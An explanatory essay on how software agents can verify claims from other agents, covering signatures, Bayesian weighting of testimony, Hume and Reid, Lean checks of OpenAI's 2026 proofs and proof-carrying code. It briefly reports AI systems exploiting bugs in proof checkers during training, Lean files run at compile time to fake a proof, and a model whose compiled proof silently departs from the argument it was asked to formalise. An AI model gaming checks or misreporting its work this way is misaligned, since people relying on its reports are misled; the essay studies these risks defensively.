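# How autonomous agents can establish trust in claims received from other agents

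## What has to be checked when one agent tells another something

An autonomous agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or organisation without a human approving each step. Some agents run on language models and handle orders, code or payments, while others steer vehicles and robots. When agents work together, one may report that a theorem has a proof or that the road ahead is clear, and another has to decide whether to act on the report. A statement of fact that one agent sends to another is a claim. When the receiver has only the sender's word for it, the claim is testimony.

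Suppose agent A handles a shop's customer service and agent B controls its payments. A asks B to refund an order in full, and says that a manager approved the refund and that the automated tests of the refund program passed. B has to check whether the message really came from A, whether A's claims, if true, justify the refund, and whether they are true. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A could really have sent the message but reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a false claim that a manager approved the refund.

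*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) divides the problem into five questions: who is acting, whether the actor has permission, who vouches for the claim, what anyone can verify independently, and whether to trust the actor in future. It is a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. The task force has not endorsed it, and it was due to expire on October 6, 2026. The question about permission is still a useful addition, because A may be who it claims to be and be truthful, but have no authority to request refunds.

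### Valid and sound arguments

A premise is a statement that an argument takes as given. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The encyclopedia gives an example that is valid but unsound because its premises are false: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices.

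Validity depends on form alone, and that is why a machine can check it. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows by the rules; the small trusted core that does the confirming is the kernel. The checker works on formal statements, which are claims written in a logical language that it can read. Suppose the customer paid 50, and A sends B this proof:

1. price = 100 (premise)
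2. refund = price (premise)
3. refund = 100 (from 1 and 2, putting equals for equals)

The checker accepts the proof. Lines 1 and 2 are labelled "premise", so the checker does not need to derive them. For line 3, it applies the rule for equals by replacing "price" in line 2 with "100", which line 1 says is equal to it. It then compares the result with line 3 symbol by symbol and finds that they match. The checker never consults a price list, and it would have followed the same steps to the same result if A had written "x" instead of "price" throughout. B relies on this valid proof and pays out 100 for an item that cost 50.

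This is a limit of logic itself, not of any particular program. Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness* uses the example of whether protozoa are animals, which is a question for biology. Similarly, finding out what the customer paid requires checking the shop's sales records.

Lean, a programming language and proof checker, has the same limit. In Lean, an axiom is a statement adopted without proof. According to *Axioms*, in Lean's manual, a proof that relies on an axiom deserves trust only so far as the axiom is true and consistent with the other axioms in use. Lean cannot check whether newly added axioms are consistent. The manual gives an example that adopts a false axiom and derives 2 = 5 in one line. The refund case can go wrong the same way. If a second agent supplies the correct premise, price = 50, and B also keeps the earlier premise, price = 100, then 50 = 100 follows.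 Any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the customer is owed a million.

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom on which a theorem rests, including those used in the proofs of other theorems it depends on. B could compare that list with the premises it is prepared to accept and reject the theorem if it rests on any others. This would give B a short list of facts to look up instead of a vague worry about A's argument.

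An argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. If the manager never approved the refund, B has lost a reason to pay, but the shop may owe the money anyway. A proof about a program is also only as useful as the program's specification, the formal statement of what the program is required to do. A specification for the refund program might require that no refund exceed the amount the customer paid. A checker can confirm that the program meets that requirement, but not that it is the requirement the shop wanted.

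### What can stand behind a premise

A digital signature is a code that shows which key signed a message and that the message has not changed since. *About Trust and Proof*, by Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller, describes how this usually works: the sender signs with a private key, and anyone can validate the signature with the matching public key. B can therefore confirm that A's key signed the refund request, but not that the tests passed. If a thief has copied the key, the signature doesn't show that A sent the message either.

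Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. For "the refund tests passed", the record would give the version of the program, the machine that ran the tests, the time, and any later edits to the output. Such a record can be wrong. In the system that Al Wardani and her colleagues built for sharing theorems, each result can carry a label naming the tool that produced it, but they point out that the label does not guarantee that anyone used the tool. Only the agent that signs the result can vouch for that, so B still has to trust the signer.

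An attestation is a signed statement, made by a party or device other than the claimant, that something was the case. Examples are the manager's own signed approval and a signed statement from the test server that the run finished without failures. Sharif also uses the word for statements that agents sign about themselves, but he considers these insufficient because a compromised agent, or one with a malicious operator, can produce valid signatures on false statements. His remedy is a tamper-evident log of each action, which preserves what A wrote at the time, whether or not it was true.

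An empirical check tests a claim against the world by observing, measuring or rerunning something. B can rerun the refund tests, which takes some time and computing, and it can look up what the customer paid. The manager's approval is harder to check because it was an event B cannot rerun, and asking the manager produces more testimony, though from a better-placed witness.

Each of these checks has a trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly and honestly for the result to be reliable. For the manager's signature, the base includes the device that holds the manager's key, the directory that matches keys to people, and B's verification code. For a rerun, it includes the test machine, the tests themselves, and the assumption that B tested the same version of the program that will make the payment.

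Al Wardani and colleagues argue that even mathematical proof requires trust, because formal proofs are so large that only programs can check them, and programs can be wrong. Even carefully built checkers have had errors that let through proofs of false statements. Lean's designers limit how much code must be trusted by having the kernel check proofs. When a proof also depends on Lean's entire compiler, which is much larger, a special axiom marks this so that readers can see they are trusting more code.

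The same group demonstrated this accounting in a case where one prover accepts another's results. They used the prover Abella to show that the nth Fibonacci number equals n² only when n is 0, 1 or 12. Abella has little built-in arithmetic, so they used a second prover, Coq, to prove the lemma that the nth Fibonacci number is larger than n² from n = 13 onward, and a logic-programming system to compute the cases from 0 to 12. They then translated these results into Abella's language by hand and signed the translation to take responsibility for it. Anyone who relies on the final theorem without rechecking it is trusting the three systems, the hand translation, and the holders of the signing keys. The mathematics is easy, and the group did not measure error rates or test the system against an attacker. But rechecking everything is not always realistic. The group cites a proof certificate for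 the problem Schur Number Five that fills two petabytes.

### How far a report should move belief

B will seldom reach certainty, so it needs a rule for how much a report is worth. Bayes' rule supplies one. Let h be the probability B gave to "the tests passed" before the message arrived, p the probability that the sender reports "passed" if they did pass, and q the probability that the sender reports "passed" if they did not. After the report, B's probability should be

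h × p / (h × p + (1 − h) × q).

In this example with invented numbers, B starts with a probability of 0.70 that the tests passed, because most test runs in this shop succeed. A reports "passed" with probability 0.98 when the tests passed and 0.30 when they did not, perhaps because it sometimes reads an unfinished run as a success. The top of the fraction is 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686. The bottom adds 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090 to that, so after A's report, B's probability that the tests passed is 0.686 / 0.776, or about 0.88.

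Now suppose B ignores A and checks an independent record, a log on the test server that A cannot write to. The log shows a pass with probability 0.95 if the tests passed and 0.01 if they did not. If the log shows a pass, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.665 / 0.668, about 0.9955, that the tests passed.

| Source of the report | "Passed" if true | "Passed" if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.70 | Belief, starting from 0.10 |
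|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.98 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Server log | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.9955 | 0.91 |

The likelihood ratio, p divided by q, is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The log misses more genuine passes than A does, but it is far better evidence because it almost never shows a pass that did not happen. An agent that always reports "passed" is right about every successful run, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so its reports should not change B's confidence in the claim at all.

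A's reports of failure are much stronger evidence than its reports of success. If A had reported that the tests failed, B's belief that they passed should drop from 0.70 to about 0.06, because A rarely reports a failure that did not occur.

Whether 0.88 is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If paying after a failed test does nine times as much harm as withholding payment after a successful one, B should pay only when its belief exceeds 0.90. A's word leaves B's belief just below that threshold, while the log raises it well above. Having both helps further only if their errors are independent. If the log copies what A sent, it adds nothing to A's report. The same problem arises whenever an agent weighs several sources.

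All of this assumes that B knows p and q, but nobody gives B the figure of 0.30. Philosophers were arguing about what someone in B's position may assume without it long before there were software agents.

### Hume and Reid on testimony

Hume, in *Of Miracles*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that confidence in witnesses comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". He thought people believe reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts, not because of any built-in connection between the two. His grounds for suspicion included witnesses who contradict each other, are few in number, or have an interest in what they affirm. He also thought that a given report should persuade less when the alleged fact is more unusual, an effect visible in the last column of the table.

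Following Hume, B would check how many of A's earlier reports of passed tests were true and estimate p and q from the count. If A had no history, B would rerun the tests or ask for the server log rather than pay on A's word. B would also be more careful because A is the one requesting the refund.

Thomas Reid took the opposite view in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*). *Reid on Testimony and Perception* explains his position that people should trust testimony, just as they trust their eyes, unless they have reason to think it untrustworthy. Both sometimes err, but he did not see this as an objection because all human faculties do. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes this as a default rule of accepting what others assert, which children apply without limit and learn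 to override as they grow up. On Reid's view, B may believe A and proceed unless there is evidence against the message, such as an invalid signature or a log entry showing a failed run.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects the objections to both sides. Hume is regarded in the modern debate as the founder of one side, "reductionism", though *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O'Brien, 2020) treats this as an interpretation of Hume. Critics say that demanding a record leads in a circle, because B asks C to confirm A's reliability, then asks D to confirm C's, and so on until someone relies on A again. A narrower version of the demand avoids this by requiring reasons only for trusting this speaker on this subject, which B can gather by rerunning a sample of A's tests. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems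 right to believe the answer despite knowing nothing of the stranger's record, which is a problem for the narrower version.

The standard objection to Reid's view is that it allows gullibility. In one example from the literature, visiting aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no reason to believe the report, although there is no particular reason to doubt it.

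A message from an unknown agent seems more like the notebook than the stranger in the street. Reid's case depends on humans being naturally disposed to tell the truth and to sense when a speaker can't be trusted. Hume also relied on human qualities, such as shame at being caught in a lie, but he insisted that experience had to establish them. B can't assume that a program has any of these qualities, but it can follow Hume's advice and count how often the agent's messages prove true. This favours Hume's approach at first contact, at least where a wrong payment is expensive. After several hundred checked messages, Reid and Hume would give B much the same advice.

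If B applied Hume's rule strictly, though, it couldn't trust a new agent until someone had done the work of checking enough of its claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes hybrid views, on which the hearer needs only modest reasons for trust, provided the speaker is reliable. B might approximate one by paying small refunds on a new agent's word, rerunning a random share of the tests, and raising the refund limit as the agent's record grows.

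## OpenAI's machine-checked proofs of 2026

An agent with no track record can still convince B if its claim comes with something B can check alone. This is easiest in mathematics, where the sender can attach a formal proof and B can run a proof checker on it. In 2026 OpenAI released proofs of this kind for several famous open problems, and much of the debate since then has been about the parts that no checker covers.

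The first batch came out on 1 August in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced results on ten problems, from the density of sphere packings to a lattice problem related to post-quantum cryptography. An internal version of a model called Astra found the arguments, using computing that OpenAI priced at roughly $2,000 in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results.

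In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the new proof of a problem he had worked on in 2016 was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", and added that he would need time to digest it. This is a reasonable reaction to a formal proof, provided the reader knows what the Lean file covers.

### What the Lean files establish

In Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and the statement it proves is the type of that code, much as "whole number" might be the type of a variable in another language. Lean's kernel checks a proof by working out its type and comparing that with the statement. The check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, so a model can guess wildly before submitting one.

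An author can write `sorry` where a proof is missing. Lean still compiles the file, with a warning, and fills the gap with an axiom that could prove anything. "No sorry" means that the author left no such gaps. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) examined OpenAI's files and found that the project's metadata records no unproved steps and permits only three axioms, which Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, also relies on.

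Those axioms are `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second makes the classes of two equivalent objects equal when a mathematician sorts objects into classes, such as when treating 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction. The third picks a member from any nonempty collection, without giving a method for finding it. Ordinary mathematics uses all three freely. If B ran `#print axioms` on these theorems, it would find no borrowed assumptions to look up.

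B also has to be sure that the file proves the statement it appears to prove. In a chat between Myers and Rute (2025), Myers said that confirming this is "more complicated than one might hope", and that AI systems can discover bugs in the process that checks their proofs during training. A Lean file can run code while it compiles, which a hostile or over-trained sender could exploit to make the file appear to prove something it doesn't.

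Lean's *Comparator* describes a separate program for this job. The receiver keeps a trusted "challenge" file that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the sender supplies a "solution" file. Comparator compiles the solution inside a sandbox and exports the result in a plain format. It then checks that the statement and its definitions match the challenge, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. It can also run a second kernel, nanoda, so that a bug in one kernel alone wouldn't let a bad proof through. OpenAI supplied settings for Comparator with the second kernel switched on. The receiver must then also trust the sandbox, the export tool and Comparator itself. An October 2025 version of the instructions, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, warned that nobody had independently tested the program against malicious input.

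In the August release, though, OpenAI also supplied the challenge files. Comparator could confirm that OpenAI's proofs matched OpenAI's statements, but someone had to read the statements to know whether they were the ones mathematicians cared about.

### How much was left to read

Kallel and El Louadi measured 55.6 KB of statements in twelve files and 20.6 MB of proofs in ten, a ratio of 1 to 379. The statement that later caused trouble, for the result on Connes's rigidity conjecture, is 223 lines long.

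The definitions are the hard part to check. Each of the twelve files imports all of Mathlib, but together they add 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorem statements. The file on spherical codes has 60 local definitions for four theorems, while the one on "non-sofic" groups has only three definitions. Many people have used and tested Mathlib's definitions, but nobody outside OpenAI had tested these new ones, so a reader had to compare each with the standard meaning of the term. Doing this for the Connes file takes someone who knows von Neumann algebras, reads Lean fluently, and can give days to another organisation's claim.

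OpenAI's metadata lists the whole project's review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with May 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. That same day, five mathematicians published a version that they had digested and verified themselves, and the result soon entered the literature. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on two cases. The label is also only an entry in a file and, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, doesn't prove that no person at OpenAI read the statements.

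### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. Each group can be used to build a larger object called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen when the groups meet two conditions. The first is that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A conjugate of an element is the result of doing some operation, then the element, then undoing the first operation. The second condition is "property (T)", a form of rigidity. A counterexample is a pair of different groups that meet both conditions and produce the same algebra.

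*ICC Property (T) Groups Without W\*-Superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains OpenAI's construction using carrying in binary addition. A toy version uses the four two-digit binary numbers. Without carrying, any number plus itself gives 00, but with carrying, 01 plus 01 gives 10, so the same numbers form two different groups. OpenAI's basic pair of groups differs in a similar way, and the algebra doesn't retain enough information about the addition to distinguish the two groups.

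Within a day of the announcement, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups fail the first condition. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and commentators pointed to an apparent error in the critique's group theory. Others found that the institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website and that the text looked machine-written. Some people settled the matter for themselves by asking language models which side was right. On 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved. As far as they could tell, no qualified specialist had read the 223 lines and publicly explained their meaning, and nobody appears to have done so since.

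The critique could be right about less than this history suggests. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement explicitly includes the condition on conjugates and defines it in the standard way. A counterexample is a claim that certain groups exist, so if the kernel worked correctly, the groups in the Lean file satisfy that condition. The critique could then be right only about the groups in the written manuscript, if those are different. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether the lemmas behind the condition apply to the construction OpenAI used, but the kernel has already checked this for the construction in Lean. The remaining doubt is about the other definitions in the file.

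Zhou's paper, posted in August, adds a second counterexample. He had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and a system of cooperating agents found most of the construction under his guidance. He checked selected parts in Lean and takes responsibility for the whole. His groups differ from OpenAI's, so if his proof is correct, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof is wrong. He also says OpenAI's groups meet both conditions, though he doesn't go through OpenAI's proof.

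B should therefore be more confident that the conjecture is false than that OpenAI's manuscript has no errors. The two counterexamples aren't fully independent, since OpenAI models contributed to both and both use the same general principle. An entry in MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, treats OpenAI's groups as established, but it cites OpenAI's own chapter for them, so it adds little evidence, like a server log that copies what A sent.

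### How a formal statement can miss its question

Kallel and El Louadi list six kinds of possible mismatch for people who audit statements. This section uses plainer names for the six kinds than they do.

| Mismatch | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier order | "For every X there is a Y" replaces "there is one Y for every X" | The constant in Flyspeck |
| Substitute statement | The author formalises something more convenient and argues informally that it gives the original | Flyspeck's density in a finite container, instead of a limit |
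| Local definition | A new definition replaces one that many people have tested | The 218 definitions in the August files |
| Narrower range | The formal statement covers fewer objects than the informal one | Property (T) in the Connes file |
| Condition met in form only | The constructed object passes the formal test but may not be the intended object | The Connes dispute |
| Encoding | A claim about computation depends on the author's own model of a computer | The August lattice result, with its own Turing machines |

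Flyspeck, which supplies the first two examples, was the project that produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74 per cent. Inside a ball of finite radius r, edge effects can push the density slightly higher, so the bound there is

π/√18 + c/r.

In 2017 Scharf pointed out that the argument of Thomas Hales, who led the project, lets the constant c depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement needs one constant for all packings. The two versions are:

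1. For every packing there is a c such that the bound holds for every r.
2. There is a c such that the bound holds for every packing and every r.

Suppose an engineer wants a radius at which no packing can exceed the limit by more than 0.01. Under the second version, a radius of 500 is enough if c is 5. Under the first, one packing might have c = 5 and another c = 5,000, which needs a radius of 500,000. Other packings could have an even larger c, so the engineer can't name a radius that works for all of them.

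For any single packing, c/r tends to zero as r grows, so both versions give the same limit and the usual form of the Kepler conjecture still follows. The error would matter only to someone who relied on the stronger version. The kernel cannot detect it because both statements are well formed and a proof of the weaker one is valid.

The "narrower range" example shows what an audit involves. The Connes file defines property (T) by looking at how a group acts on Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions, but it includes only spaces from one level of Lean's hierarchy of types. A countable group apparently can't satisfy this definition without having property (T), because any action that violated the property would already violate it on a part small enough to have a copy at the lowest level. Zhou makes the same reduction in his own proof. The restriction therefore looks harmless,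 but it took some operator theory to see that, and the file has 21 other local definitions.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a much more famous problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can reach a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that about 10,000 agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, proved in 88 hours that it can. Another model translated the result into Lean in 17 more hours. According to the article, people still had to confirm that the Lean statement was the intended one.

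*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), which appeared on 6 October, examined a different gap by comparing the written proof with the Lean proof. Even if both prove the same theorem, they may use different arguments, in which case checking one reveals little about the other.

The first example is the true, school-level theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A deliberately wrong proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 while p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is also negative there. When given this proof and asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof that compiled but used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who checked only whether the file compiled would conclude that the wrong proof had passed.

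This is to be expected from the usual procedure, in which a model drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts the proof. No step compares the accepted proof with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can produce an accepted proof only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar departure in Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes release. The lemma concerns the equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative in one fixed direction and F is a given smooth function. The paper bounds the size of φ and its first m derivatives using F and its first m + 4 derivatives, while the bound in the closest Lean theorem uses F and its first m + 5 derivatives.

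The extra derivative comes from how each proof makes an infinite series converge. Both proofs break F into waves with frequencies k on a two-dimensional grid. Taking m derivatives of φ can multiply a wave by about |k|ᵐ, and undoing N can multiply it by another |k|. Each derivative of F that a proof controls lets it divide the bound on a wave by |k|. The series converges if its terms shrink fast enough, which here means faster than 1/|k|². The paper bounds the terms by a multiple of 1/|k|³, which takes m + 1 + 3 derivatives. The Lean proof uses 1/|k|⁴, which takes m + 1 + 4.

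The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about F. But a smooth function has derivatives of every order, so a proof can often use one more without difficulty, and the complete Lean proof compiled with the weaker lemma. The paper's count of derivatives is also correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They found a second mismatch, in a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean proof obtains a different estimate by a different method.

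This undermines the inference from "the Lean file compiles" to "the paper is correct", but it isn't evidence against the theorem. If B needs only the theorem and trusts the formal statement, it can rely on the Lean file and ignore the paper. But this Lean theorem doesn't cover the four-derivative estimate from Lemma 8.6, so if B wants to reuse that estimate, it should either read the paper's proof or make do with five derivatives.

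Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. That is plausible, but it would mean that Lean has checked only one of them and people have to check the other. At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

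OpenAI made its next Millennium Prize claim on 26 October, when it said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. It is withholding the entire 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so for now there is only OpenAI's word for the claim.

### Whether a machine can check meaning

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes reliable because people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They thought formal proofs about programs could never earn the same trust because they were too long and dull for anyone to read. Proof checkers have since done much better than their essay suggested. But the Connes file is a fair example of what worried them, because it passed every mechanical test and yet no specialist had published a reading of it.

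James Fetzer made a more precise argument in 1988. He argued that a formal proof can establish only relations between formal objects, so it can't establish that a formal object matches something outside the formal system, which in his case was the behaviour of a physical machine. Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematical questions. Suppose B wants to check by machine that the formal statement S means the same as the informal question Q. The machine can compare only formal things, so B needs a formal version of Q, called S′. A proof can then show that S and S′ are equivalent, but B still has to know whether S′ means the same as Q, which is the same problem it had with S.

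The argument is right that somebody must eventually judge whether a formal sentence means the same as an informal one, and that no proof backs that judgement. Kallel and El Louadi also say that the judgement must be human, but that doesn't follow. A language model can compare the two versions and assess whether they match. Formal work can also make the final judgement easier. If OpenAI proved in Lean that its local definition of a term was equivalent to one in Mathlib, a reader would have to judge only the Mathlib definition, which many others have already examined.

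Bastounis and colleagues, who describe their manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming, also asked GPT-6 Astra to compare Lemma 8.6 with the Lean code. It found the four-against-five mismatch in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. They had helped it by naming the lemma in the prompt and saying that they suspected a mistranslation. The model's answer is itself a claim that needs checking, and the line numbers it gave for the theorem differ from theirs, perhaps because it read another version of the file.

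Still, the model's report was easy to check because it named an equation and a theorem, and a person could look up both and compare the 4 with the 5. If the model had reported no mismatch, there would have been nothing specific to look up. To decide how much to trust that answer, B would need to know how often the model misses real mismatches.

One project from spring 2026 suggests that the miss rate can be high. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Lean users then reviewed the results. For one book, Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, but a reviewer, Jack McCarthy, couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. This is one critic's count for one book, but Hume would have B consult this sort of record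 before taking an AI reviewer's word.

Another source of records is Lean Pool, an archive of 211 formalisation projects that AI agents maintain. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reports that the archive's language-model reviewers approve most submissions. AI wrote almost all of the paper apart from its first page. The median cost was about $0.20 for an earlier set of 285 reviews, and about $89 at list prices for six reviews by a newer service. Nobody has independently labelled the verdicts as right or wrong, so B cannot tell how accurate the reviews are at either price.

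### A theorem about all texts

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to make the effort hopeless. They describe it informally as showing that faithful translation by AI is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general.

Their example is a textbook that lists infinitely many polynomial equations. For the equation numbered e, the author defines n as the smallest whole number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. No program can decide that for every e, even if it is given the answers to the halting problem.

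Lean may not expose the problem. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one, and r is undefined. A careless translation would use a Lean function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Then n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the file compiles with a correct proof about a number that the textbook never defined.

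The theorem rules out a translator that works on every text, but it doesn't establish how hard a particular text is. Anyone can see the trouble with the equation above in one line, just as programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. The Connes file is hard to check because few people could read it, and a theorem about infinitely many textbooks has no bearing on that.

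### Borrowed results

Most proofs, including Zhou's, use earlier theorems that nobody has formalised. Zhou relies on a result that Yehuda Shalom published in 2006 to show that his groups have property (T). Someone formalising Zhou's proof in Lean could formalise Shalom's theorem first, which might take far longer than the rest, or could make the final theorem conditional, stating that if Shalom's theorem holds, then these two groups refute the conjecture.

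A conditional theorem needs no `sorry` and no new axiom, because it includes the borrowed result as a hypothesis in its own statement, where every reader can see it. If the hypothesis is false, the error affects only that theorem and doesn't spread as the false price did in the refund example. B has to look up one published result, Shalom's theorem, and check how the formaliser stated it, since a hypothesis can go wrong in all six ways listed in the table. If someone later proves Shalom's theorem in Lean, they can supply the proof and remove the condition.

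The Lean Pool archive forbids `sorry` and any axiom beyond Lean's three standard axioms, so a project that relies on an unformalised result has to declare it as a hypothesis. Anyone who wants to build on the archive's "Infinite Connes rigidity" project should therefore first read the hypotheses of its main theorem.

The second approach is to accept another prover's result without rechecking it and to record having done so. Al Wardani and colleagues designed the framework behind their Fibonacci proof for this purpose. In this framework, an agent is a pair of cryptographic keys, and one person who uses two provers may count as two agents. An agent can sign a statement as a theorem, as a conjecture, or as a theorem that depends on some lemma. Each user keeps a list of trusted agents. If the list includes the key that signed a lemma, the user can use the lemma without rechecking it. If not, the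 user can still refer to it as someone else's assertion. Computers use the same idea at startup, when they load only code signed with a key on an approved list.

The framework also records what each signature covers. A statement consists of the language, including the version of the prover; the context, which holds any definitions that aren't standard; and the formula itself. Its identifier is a hash, a short code computed from its content. In the Connes case, a specialist's signature would cover the formula and all 22 local definitions, and a change to any of them would produce a new identifier that the specialist had not signed. The same definition also gets different identifiers if it is worded differently in two provers. Because the framework treats each statement as plain text, it can't detect that the two are equivalent. Someone has to read both and sign a statement that connects them,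 as in the Fibonacci case.

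## Programs that arrive with a safety proof

A sender can attach a proof to a program as well as to a theorem. In the 1990s operating systems faced a version of B's problem. Applications wanted to install small programs of their own inside the operating system, where they would run fastest, but a faulty program there could overwrite anything in memory. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the sender supply a formal proof that the program obeys the receiver's rules, an approach they called proof-carrying code. (The kernel in their title is the core of an operating system and has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof checker.)

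Their main example was the packet filter. Data crosses a network in small blocks called packets, and an application needs only some of those that reach its computer. It therefore gives the operating system a filter, a short program that examines each packet and determines whether the application should receive it.

### From a safety policy to a checked proof

The receiver first publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, this policy had four rules. A filter could read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory, and write only to the scratch area. It could jump only forwards in its own code, which rules out endless loops. It also had to leave certain registers (the processor's own storage slots) unchanged.

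The policy also lists what the operating system guarantees whenever it calls a filter, and the proof uses these guarantees as premises. Register r1 will hold the packet's address, and r2 will hold its length in bytes, which is at least 64. The filter reads eight bytes at a time, and it may safely read at address r1 + i if i is a multiple of 8 that is at least 0 and less than r2.

Next comes the condition to be proved, which a program called a condition generator works out from the filter's code. Take a toy filter with two instructions:

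1. Load the eight bytes at address r1 + 8.
2. Return.

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. The return instruction requires nothing, and the load requires that r1 + 8 be readable. The condition to prove is therefore that r1 + 8 is readable whenever the operating system's guarantees hold. This is true because 8 is a multiple of 8 and is less than r2, which is at least 64.

If the filter loaded from r1 + 64 instead, the condition would be false, because a packet can be exactly 64 bytes long and the load would then read past its end. The sender could fix this by making the filter first test whether r2 is greater than 64 and skip the load if it isn't. The generator would turn the test into an assumption, so the condition would become "if r2 is greater than 64, then r1 + 64 is readable", which the sender can prove.

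The sender then proves the condition and attaches the proof to the program. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the receiver runs the generator itself on the code that arrived, instead of accepting the sender's version of the condition, and checks the proof against the result. If the check succeeds, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes with no further checks.

Necula and Lee tried this with four packet filters on a 175 MHz workstation. Their prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no help, and checking a proof took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalents in the standard system of the time, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. The filter that picks out traffic for one port had to process 1,200 packets to save as much time as checking its proof had taken. That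 was little more than a second of traffic on the university network they recorded.

Filters are an easy case because they have no loops. A safety proof for a program with a loop needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop, and Necula and Lee had to write theirs by hand for a routine of only 39 instructions. No method can find a safety proof for every safe program. But the sender has to find the proof, and can restructure the program or add run-time tests until one is easy to find.

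### What the receiver still has to trust

The receiver doesn't need to trust the sender or anyone who handled the program on the way. If an attacker changes the code, the condition to be proved usually changes too, so the old proof no longer fits. A damaged proof fails the check. An attacker could change both the code and the proof and still pass, but only if the new program also obeys the policy. A digital signature doesn't show that a program obeys the policy, only whose key signed it.

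This protection covers only what the policy requires. The policy for filters doesn't restrict which packets a filter accepts or rejects, so a filter that rejected every packet would pass. It would be safe for the operating system, but the application would receive no packets.

The trusted base was larger than Necula's description of it, which listed the checker (a few pages of code) and the soundness of the safety policy. The receiver also had to trust the condition generator. Appel (2001) pointed out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the generator in one later system had 23,000 lines of C. Because the sender and receiver run the same generator, a bug in it may lead the sender to prove the wrong condition and the receiver to accept it.

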